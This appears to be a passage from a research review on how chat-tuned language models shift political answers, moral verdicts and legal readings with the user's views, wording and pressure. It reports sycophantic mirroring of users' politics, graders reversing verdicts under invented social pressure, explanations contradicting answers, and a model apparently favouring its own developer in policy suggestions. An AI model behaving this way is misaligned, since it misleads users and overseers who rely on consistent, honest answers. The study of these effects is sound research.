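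A test that stops at the first answer would miss much of this behaviour. On Catalonia, DeepSeek took a position in only 19% of its first answers, but in 95% after the user pressed it once.

### Loaded terms and premises

Users also reveal their politics through vocabulary. *Framing the Narrative* tested ten models on pairs of questions that differed only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Every model's answers moved towards the side whose term the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

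Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs among the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% among the three closed models. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in no more than 0.9%.

The paired terms are not exact synonyms. "Illegal" implies that someone broke the law, while "undocumented" implies only that papers are missing, so part of the shift may occur because the model is answering a slightly different question.

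The same problem is worse for premises. In that part of the experiment, one version of a question might mention the pressure immigration puts on public services, and another its contribution to economic growth. The average shift was 1.14 points. But a model could rate its agreement with both "Immigration strains public services" and "Immigration helps the economy grow" at 4 out of 5, since both can be true. The multiple-choice scoring reverses the scale for the first statement, which turns its 4 into a 2, so the model appears to have moved two points although its position hasn't changed. The researchers accept that their multiple-choice figures for premises measure agreement with the statements rather than a pure change in position.

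The study's strongest evidence of mirroring comes from short biographies of the user, because the question stayed the same and the biography contained no argument. Stating that the user was liberal rather than conservative moved the answers by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

### The language of the question

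In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 subjects in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten from neutral instructions. A probe fitted to the first two sets then placed the neutral passages between them. This shows how close a model's "neutral" writing is to its own writing for and against the position, but not whether it is left-wing or right-wing.

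Only 12% of the variation in these placements was systematic. The other 88% was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same subject, in response to prompts that differed in their wording, the genre they requested and the aspect of the subject they named. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%, which is about 7% and little more than 1% of the total variation.

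No language pushed every subject in the same direction. The researchers translated each phrase only once, so a poor word choice could look like an effect of the language. To gauge this, they compared prompts in the same language that used near-synonyms. Changing the synonym moved the neutral passages by 0.16 units, while changing the language moved them by 0.28. Word choice may therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not all. Language can also change a model's conclusions. Barmettler found that Llama 4 Maverick approved far more Swiss ballot proposals in Italian than in German.

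### Verdicts under pressure

A user can also keep disagreeing with a model. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models grade texts, for example on whether a message was toxic or whether an answer to a political request was a refusal. They then challenged each verdict.

Repeating the task or making trivial edits to the prompt changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted challenges changed 25% to 71%. A second model that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62% to 91%.

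When models gave yes-or-no verdicts about political refusals, an invented claim that other reviewers disagreed changed 69% of the verdicts, compared with 36% for a counterargument and 27% for mild doubt. Good arguments therefore do not seem to be the main reason models change their verdicts. Other reviewers' opinions are some evidence, but the models had no way to check that these reviewers existed.

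On tasks with known answers, the changes were mostly for the worse. Some of that would happen by chance, because a judge that is right on 80% of the items has four times as many right verdicts to change as wrong ones. The researchers also chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure. The political items have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures only the stability of those verdicts, not their accuracy.

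Many audits of political bias use models as graders. Nobody argues with the grader in an ordinary audit, so the 2% to 9% range is a better guide to the grader's stability than the higher figures, which are more relevant to someone who argues with a chatbot about politics for ten turns.

### Personalised answers before the 2026 midterms

Most of these experiments use invented users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit that used real ones. Researchers at Princeton University ran it in the last days before the US midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT about candidates, government policy, local news and how to vote. It asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice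 with it off.

Two models, which were not told whether memory was on, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). Asking the same question twice showed how much the slant varied when the memory setting stayed the same. Switching memory on changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than that, or about 0.1 points on the scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright.

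The average change can be small even when a few answers change a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

The preliminary figures show much smaller effects than Timoneda's audit, probably for several reasons. His users state their opinions just before asking, while a real account may contain little about politics. Many of the Princeton questions were about where candidates stood, which leaves less room for a verdict. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may still receive the user's name and approximate location, so the user is not anonymous.

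### Models that look neutral to strangers

Many tests of neutrality, including the unfinished sentences in Tam's *The Neutral Mask*, give the model no information about the user. A good result on such a test may be a poor guide to how the model responds when it knows something about the person asking.

DeepSeek's answers on Catalonia depended on what the user had revealed about their own views. When the user had revealed nothing, it refused to take a position in 74% of its answers, so a test using only such conversations would have classed it as reticent. When the user had expressed a view or said they were undecided, it took a position in 65% to 82% of its answers, usually siding with the user if they had expressed a view.

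Mirroring can make a model look more neutral. GPT-5.5's first answers on abortion averaged 6.8 for strangers (somewhat in favour of legal access), 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. The answers to conservatives were closest to the middle of the scale, but only because the model had shifted towards their views from a more liberal starting point.

These models fail Fisher and colleagues' standard of uniform neutrality. To check whether a model answers different users consistently, a developer has to vary the user and report how often the model takes a position with each kind of user and what that position is. Timoneda suggests doing this at every release for one contested question, one settled question and one trivial question, because the pattern can change between versions, as it did between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3.

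For now, a neutral score from a test that tells the model nothing about the user is reasonable evidence of how it will answer someone who opens a new chat and asks a single question, but weaker evidence of how it will answer someone who first explains their politics and then insists on a verdict. The score applies more reliably across users on settled questions, since most of the assistants Timoneda tested gave climate sceptics the same answer as everyone else.

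Isley and colleagues found that simply asking models to be more receptive to users could also make them more deferential. When the models first settled on their own judgement and then addressed the user's view, they became much more receptive but no more deferential. On a contested political question, a model could first write the answer it would give someone it knew nothing about, then adapt the explanation to the user without changing the conclusion.

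## Moral judgment after chat training

The wording of a question can change a model's conclusion even when the user reveals nothing about themselves and neither wording favours a side. Moral dilemmas are useful for studying this because researchers can reverse the question without changing the situation.

### One dilemma, two wordings

In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it instead. The choice is the same, so anyone who answers no to one should answer yes to the other. If a model answers no to both, its advice to stay or leave depends on how the question is worded.

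This is a *yes-no bias*, a tendency to choose one of the two words regardless of what it means in context. *Omission bias* is a preference for inaction when the outcomes do not justify it. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but advises against arranging the same operation if it is not. The patient and the risks are the same in both cases, so medical judgement can't explain both answers.

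The two biases are easy to confuse, because people usually ask whether to do something, and "no" then means doing nothing. In another of Lee and colleagues' dilemmas, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. The driver could face any of these four questions:

| Situation | Question | What "no" means | What happens after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
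| The friend is waiting for instructions | Will you have your friend put the deer down? | Doing nothing | The deer goes on suffering |
| The friend is waiting for instructions | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Acting | The deer dies quickly |
| The friend is about to put the deer down | Will you stop your friend? | Doing nothing | The deer dies quickly |
| The friend is about to put the deer down | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Acting | The deer goes on suffering |

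A model with a pure omission bias would answer no, yes, no, yes, while a model biased toward the word "no" would answer no to all four.

### How models compare with people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for both biases in four studies, reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, in which following a moral rule conflicts with weighing costs and benefits. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

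On the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, this was true whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Respect for rules doesn't explain the pattern, because a strict rule-follower would act when a rule required it. On the other nine problems, the models were more altruistic than people and more willing to give money away, so they weren't reluctant to act in general.

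The second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. People's answers stayed fairly stable. The models again preferred inaction, and most also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, listed GPT-4o as an exception to this tendency to answer "no".

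Most people rarely face trolley problems or decisions about assisted suicide, so the third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. The models still showed both biases strongly, unlike the participants.

### Llama 3.1 before and after chat training

The fourth study is the most relevant to alignment training. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

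The chat model recommended inaction more often than the base model did. Because the studies recorded which course a model chose and ignored its tone and caveats, this difference is evidence that training changed the model's conclusions. The claim that training changes only framing therefore seems false for this model on these dilemmas.

As with the political surveys, the base model may have had no positions to change. If it picked "yes" or "no" at random on the two deer questions in which "no" means doing nothing, it would answer no to both a quarter of the time and yes to both another quarter, so the two errors would cancel out. Centaur makes this explanation less likely, since a model trained on people's choices should predict them better than chance. It also shows that fine-tuning does not always produce the biases. But Centaur is not a neutral control, because it learned to imitate people,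 who have no marked yes-no bias.

Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had "induced the biases". The paper more cautiously reports some evidence that chat training is the source. This caution is justified because the comparison covers only one model family. Chat training also combines instruction-following, politeness, safety and much else, and at least three of its parts could be responsible.

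One possible explanation for the omission bias is caution. Raters may dislike advice to do something drastic more than advice to wait, which would teach the model to prefer inaction whether that means answering "yes" or "no". Some of this caution may be sensible in an adviser who has read only one paragraph about someone's life. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* considers judging a bias by how well it works in practice. An omission bias might sometimes pass that test, but a yes-no bias could hardly do so, because it gives opposite advice on the same facts when the question is reworded.

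Another possible explanation is a habit of refusing. Safety training rewards a model for turning down many requests, and the model might also start answering "no" to questions that ask for a judgment. It would then say "no" even when "yes" would mean doing nothing.

The answer format could also cause the bias. Training teaches a chat model to give short answers in a set form, and the model may learn to favor a certain word, label or position. If so, the bias should change when researchers relabel the options, and mostly disappear when the model answers in its own words.

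### When a label changes the verdict

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that format had a large effect on models' choices in a test based on the Moral Machine experiment. In the test, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model has to choose which group of people or animals survives. An earlier study had labelled the two options "Case 1" and "Case 2" and concluded that models had definite preferences, such as saving more lives.

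Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got the same results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's apparent preferences reversed. This was partly because, in the original dilemmas about numbers, the option that saved more people was Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore seem to prefer saving more people, or fewer if it always picked Case 2.

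They then balanced the materials and tested more models. Changing only the labels changed 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Even Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt on fewer than 13% of the dilemmas.

Some of its preferences were sturdier than that figure suggests. For dilemmas that differed in one respect only, Oh and Demberg compared the answers to three prompts at a time: the original, a variant, and the same variant with "(A)" and "(B)" labels. If a model guessed, the three answers would fail to match in

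$$1 - 2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 75\%$$

of cases. Llama 3.1 70B's answers failed to match in 70% of the dilemmas about men and women, which is close to guessing, but in only 16% of those about humans and pets and 22% of those about larger and smaller groups.

An early OLMo model chose "Case 2" 99% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 96% of the time after subsequent preference optimisation, which did little to remove the tendency. Oh and Demberg did not test the base model, so the tendency could have existed before either stage.

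### Separating the word from the judgement

When a model answers a yes-or-no question, its judgement is tied to a particular word and that word's position in the list of options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effects of judgement, word and position in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked separately whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, listing "yes" first in some prompts and "no" first in others.

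For each order, let *d* be the probability that the model supports the course when "yes" means support, minus the probability when "no" means support. A model that ignores the wording scores 0, and one that always says "no" scores −1. The two orders then give

$$\text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2} \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

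Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's figures imply a score of about −0.49 when "no" came first, which puts the effect of the word at −0.70 and the effect of its position at −0.21. The model had a strong bias toward the word "no" and a weak bias toward whichever option came last.

Huang tested whether Sonnet 4.5 was also biased toward negative verdicts by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". With these labels, the bias was indistinguishable from zero, so it had come from the word "no" and its position. For this model, a leftover tendency to refuse or the answer format is a more likely cause than moral caution.

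GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, it scored only −0.08 on the ordinary yes-or-no comparison and would have looked unbiased. With neutral labels, it strongly favored the affirmative verdict (+0.42), so it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. Newer models are therefore not reliably better, and not all models are biased in the direction that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025.

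These biases have most effect when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with an S-shaped curve σ:

$$P(\text{supports the course}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm k}{s}\right)$$

Here θ is how far the model's own ratings favour the course of action, on a scale from −1 to 1, *k* is the size of the wording's effect, and *s* is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1. If θ is 0.05, the model supports the action 92% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. If θ is 0.8, it supports the action more than 99% of the time under both. A researcher who uses only easy dilemmas will therefore find little bias, even in a model that is very sensitive to wording.

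Huang also let models state a decision in their own words and had other models record which course of action each answer supported. Of these answers, 97.5% committed to one. The positions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas. These models usually have a fairly stable position, but their answers to yes-or-no questions can fail to reflect it.

This weakens part of the argument based on Llama 3.1. The chat model's yes-no bias may reflect a change in how it answers rather than in its moral judgement, although a user who wants a quick yes or no still gets contradictory advice. Its omission bias is better evidence that its moral judgement changed. Huang did not measure omission bias or test any base models.

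### Whether the biases come from pretraining

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trace 32 cognitive biases mainly to pretraining, which seems to be the opposite of what Cheung and colleagues concluded. Itzhak and colleagues measured each bias by comparing responses to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked how much of a budget to allocate, and in the second prompt they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%.

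Researchers took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and the instruction dataset that goes with each. They trained each model on each dataset three times and compared the biases of the resulting models. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. A test on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned gave the same result.

The grouping was weak, however. Sorting the models by base scored 0.104 and by instruction data 0.028, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean tighter groups. Models with the same base were on average about 11% closer to one another than to the other models. The base mattered more than the data, but much of the variation had other causes, including chance differences between training runs.

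The scores before and after the original fine-tuning help reconcile the two papers. The table covers the certainty effect (overvaluing a sure outcome) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

| Bias | OLMo, base → tuned | T5, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
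| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

Both base models scored close to zero, and clear biases appeared only after fine-tuning, as in Llama 3.1. The tuned models had shifted in opposite directions on two measures, the certainty effect and valid arguments. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction typical of their base model on these measures.

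The two papers' findings are compatible. Cheung and colleagues asked whether a bias appears when a developer trains a base model for chat, while Itzhak and colleagues asked why tuned models differ from one another. Fine-tuning may bring out a bias whose direction was largely set in pretraining. That would also explain why choosing different instruction data might not remove a bias, even one that was invisible before fine-tuning.

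The experiment with swapped data also used only supervised fine-tuning. It left out preference optimisation, a large part of what makes a chat model, so it can't rule out that raters' preferences create an omission bias. Of the 32 biases, status quo bias is probably the closest to omission bias, and a pattern across all 32 is weak evidence about any one of them. Political positions may also be easier to change, since Bhatia and colleagues found that they depended heavily on the fine-tuning data.

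The obvious next experiment is to give Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas to a model such as OLMo 3 after each stage of its training. If the omission bias first appeared after preference optimisation, raters' caution would be the most likely cause.

### Omission bias in newer models

The original set had 13 moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues built a larger benchmark, OMIT, with 218 pairs of questions like the two about the deer in which "no" means doing nothing. To find hard cases, they had a model answer as a follower of each of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept the dilemmas where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

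A model that answers no to both questions in a pair counts as omission-biased, and one that answers yes to both counts as action-biased. A model that answers yes to one and no to the other chooses the same outcome both times.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
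| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Inconsistent answers alone would produce both kinds of bias about equally, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than either rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans clearly towards inaction, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o lean slightly towards action, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans strongly towards action. Lee and colleagues compared two model sizes in each of three families, and the larger model had less omission bias in all three.

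GPT-4o's result is surprising because it was one of the models that preferred inaction in Cheung and colleagues' first study. The results don't directly contradict each other, since the dilemmas differ and OMIT has no human participants, but they suggest that a model's omission bias depends a good deal on the dilemmas. OMIT's selection of dilemmas also raises the rates of omission bias. For the eight models in the main test, the rate averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all the candidates.

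A more basic problem is that "no" means inaction in every OMIT question, so a model that favoured the word "no", whatever it meant, would score as omission-biased. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours "no" in this way, so part of its 17.9% may be a yes-no bias. Adding questions in which "yes" means inaction would separate the two biases.

### What explicit reasoning changes

OMIT normally requires an immediate yes-or-no answer. Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions that made the eight models reason in writing. The table gives averages.

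| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Reasoning before answering reduced omission bias, while reasoning after a tentative answer increased it. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early "no" leads the model to use its reasoning to defend that answer. In one dilemma, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B answered immediately, it would neither report the colleague nor withdraw a report that was about to be submitted. After thinking step by step, it favoured letting the colleague keep supplying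 the medicine in both cases.

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by 16 points, but only half of that drop became consistent answers. The other half became action bias, meaning some models became inconsistent in the opposite direction. The effects also varied by model. Stating a principle first raised Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias from 49% to 90%.

Reasoning also had mixed effects in Huang's results. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the ordinary yes-or-no comparison moved 0.70 points closer to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna's score barely changed, but its preference for affirmative verdicts fell from 0.42 to 0.22, an improvement that the ordinary comparison would not have shown.

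*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning brings models closer to public opinion. It gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will cause harm unless someone pulls a lever. Each model answered every version under ten sets of instructions, nine of which named an ethical outlook such as fairness or family loyalty. This produced 3,780 answers.

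When given no named outlook, the models pulled the lever 66% of the time, so they showed no general reluctance to act. Switching on reasoning raised the rate by seven percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemini, or about two dilemmas out of 27. "Yes" always meant pulling the lever, so the increase could come from less omission bias, a weaker tendency to answer "no", or more weight on the number of lives.

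Reasoning did not clearly bring the models' answers closer to public opinion, which Ding and colleagues took from millions of votes in an online trolley game. Even the best models agreed with the majority on only 59% of the dilemmas. The paper describes a fall in agreement for Claude Sonnet, but the percentages it gives rise from 56% to 59%, so that comparison is unreliable. A poor match doesn't show that the models reasoned badly, because the players don't represent the general public and the majority can be wrong.

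The models' written explanations are more direct evidence about their reasoning. When the instructions named no outlook, 8% of the explanations contradicted the answer they accompanied, for example by arguing against pulling the lever after a "yes". When the instructions called for deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, 14% did. The models often cited a rule against harming innocent people but chose the option that saved more lives.

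## Legal interpretation and judging

Statutes, contracts and earlier decisions limit which reasons count in answering a legal question, whereas a model can appeal to any principle in a moral dilemma. Judges and researchers have tried language models on two legal tasks that need separate tests. One is finding the *ordinary meaning* of a legal text, which is how ordinary speakers of the language would understand it. The other is deciding a case, which means applying the law to the facts and saying who wins.

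Ordinary meaning depends on how people understand words, so researchers can check claims about it by asking them. If nine in ten English speakers think that installing a trampoline isn't landscaping, a model that classifies it as landscaping has the ordinary meaning wrong. A survey can't settle who should win a hard case, because judges disagree about how strictly the rules bind them.

### Formalism and legal realism

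*Formalism* is the view that judges should apply statutes and precedents (earlier decisions on the same point) and ignore everything else. *Legal realism* began in the early 20th century as the claim that policy, morality and personal psychology influence rulings in practice, whatever reasons judges give in their written opinions. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, also use the term for judging that departs from a rule when the rule would produce a bad result.

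Suppose a lease lets the landlord evict anyone who pays late, and a tenant pays a day late because she was in hospital. A formalist judge would order the eviction, while a realist judge may look for a way to avoid it. Whether a rule should give way to hardship is a contested question, and the formalist's ruling takes a side on it, though it seems more neutral because it contains no visible value judgement. A model that has learned to keep its opinions to itself could fall back on the rules and so consistently favour formalism while appearing to take no side.

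### The private-interests argument

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about ordinary meaning in two cases. One concerned whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline, and the other whether robbers had "physically restrained" people by pointing a gun at them. In separate opinions, he argued that models could help because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

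Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, reply that this describes only the early part of training. Their argument has six steps:

1. A base model has learned from everyday writing, but it hasn't learned to answer questions.
2. Judges therefore consult models that have also had alignment training.
3. The data for that training come from a small, unrepresentative group of researchers and overseas data workers, and increasingly from other models. Developers also use it to make answers fit their own design.
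4. The finished model's answers therefore reflect its developer's choices more than ordinary usage.
5. Developers have a stake in some court cases and can change a model's answers in ways that outsiders can hardly detect.
6. A judge who relies on those answers hands part of the job of interpreting the law to a private company.

The first two steps are sound. For the third, Curl and colleagues cite ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve", which they trace to data workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. This is evidence about which words a model writes. A person can pick up "delve" from colleagues without changing their view on whether a trampoline is landscaping, and the same might be true of a model's answer to that question.

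The evidence for the fifth step shows that developers can shape answers, but not that they have done so on a disputed legal term. Grok 3's instructions at one point were to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. When asked which existing laws could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, OpenAI's o3-mini refused to suggest any, but it suggested the EU's Digital Markets Act when the question named its competitor Anthropic instead. This single comparison could be due to chance. A stronger test would compare a model's readings of many contract disputes, each written in two versions, one naming the model's developer as a party and the other naming a competitor.

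Curl and colleagues also argue that a judge's use of chatbots raises concerns that the use of law clerks and dictionaries does not. Judges hire and supervise their clerks, while a company controls its chatbot and can alter it at any time. Dictionaries also come from private publishers, but they only define words, whereas a chatbot can apply a word to the facts of the case, which tempts a judge to defer more. An open model with fixed parameters would address part of this objection, since nobody could alter it during a case and both parties could test it, but it would still reflect the choices its developer made in training.

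Researchers can test the fourth step. If alignment training moves a model away from ordinary usage, the finished model should agree with ordinary people less than its base model does.

### Ordinary meaning before and after tuning

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on 138 insurance disputes. More than 1,300 English-speaking Americans had already judged the same disputes, with about 30 people judging each one. In one dispute, an artist's policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", and her bathtub full of paint cracks and leaks through the floor. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered her, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

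The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings and recorded the probability of each verdict. The table covers the six models tested before and after tuning. The middle column gives the number of "covered" verdicts on the plainest wording, "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" The last column gives *R*², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities account for, using the wording that gave that model its highest *R*².

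| Model | "Covered" verdicts out of 138, base → tuned | Best *R*², base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 28 → 59 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80 → 0 | 0.04 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3 3B | 127 → 53 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Llama 3 1B | 138 → 138 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 → 53 | 0.07 → 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 → 131 | 0.10 → 0.06 |

Most people chose "covered" in 84 of the disputes. Tuning greatly changed the verdicts of five of the six models, but in no consistent direction. Llama 8B went from finding coverage in most disputes to finding it in none, while Gemma did nearly the reverse.

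However, agreement with people mostly rose after tuning, and it rose most in the largest model. GPT-4, which has had far more alignment training than the others, agreed best, with an *R*² of 0.60. This is evidence against the simple prediction that tuning takes a model further from ordinary usage. Purushothama and colleagues had reported in an earlier version of the study that tuning slightly improved the match with human judgements.

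Both results can be true of one model, because ranking the disputes is separate from drawing the line between yes and no. The tuned Llama 70B ranked them fairly well, giving higher probabilities of coverage where more people saw coverage. But people were evenly split at the point where the model rated "not covered" 28 percentage points more probable than "covered", so its line was in the wrong place. A judge who types in a question sees only the yes or no that this line produces. If someone who knew the human answers moved the line, the model would match the majority in 79% of disputes, compared with 69% for its base version and 61% for always answering "covered".

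The comparison is also a little unfair to the base models, which may have learned how people use a word but still do badly because they haven't learned to answer questions. Political questionnaires have the same problem. Tuning could therefore make what a model has learned about usage easier to measure while also distorting it. Showing the base model several answered examples before each question would be a better test. The disputes did not involve AI companies, so the experiment can't show whether developers skew interpretations in their own favour.

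### Rewording the question

None of the 15 models gave stable verdicts across different wordings of a question. The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But even after excluding the four most troublesome wordings, the verdict stayed the same only a third of the time. A litigant could try wordings until the model gave the desired answer.

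Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested this on a larger scale with fewer questions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi took five contract disputes from an earlier article that favoured using models, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and measured how the probabilities of the two possible answers changed. The probabilities varied considerably, whichever model he used and however he extracted the answer. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may come from slight changes in the questions' meaning.

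Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accepts Choi's result and offers a rival product, Arbitrus, which gave perfectly consistent answers in a smaller version of the test. But consistency alone is easy to achieve, since both versions of Llama 1B were perfectly consistent across the 138 disputes on the plain wording because they answered "covered" every time.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein name the two problems in *Generative Misinterpretation*. A method has a *reliability gap* if small changes to the prompt or settings reverse its answers. It has an *epistemic gap* if it doesn't measure what its users think it measures. Their example of an epistemic gap is a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun's surface is. Even a large, careful and repeatable version of that survey would measure only what cereal eaters believe.

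Choi's paraphrases test for the reliability gap, and a comparison with human readers tests for the epistemic gap. The reliability gap seems to be narrowing faster in newer models. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, was fairly stable across wordings but still didn't match human judgements well. One possible reason for the mismatch is that models draw more on what people write about words, in dictionaries and language forums, than on how people use them.

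Researchers also disagree about how closely a model's answers must match laypeople's before courts can use them. In Martínez's study of real US cases, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions. Martínez concludes that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Martínez is right to compare the model's accuracy with that of courts, since judges would otherwise rely on their own intuition, which may also differ from the public's. But a second opinion helps only if judges can tell when to prefer it to their own, and a yes or no alone doesn't help them decide that.

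### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran ran the most detailed experiment on how models decide cases. They repeated a 2016 study in which Spamann and Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes trial. A military commander had supported a force that killed civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

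The study varied the precedent and the defendant, producing four versions of the case. Half the judges received a precedent holding that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction. The others received one holding that it is required, which supports reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude after the war has no obvious bearing on the legal issue, so a formalist's decision should depend on the precedent and not on which defendant the case describes.

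Spamann and Klöhn later ran the experiment on 91 students. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each version of the case 25 times, with summaries of the longest documents. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the results Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
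| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

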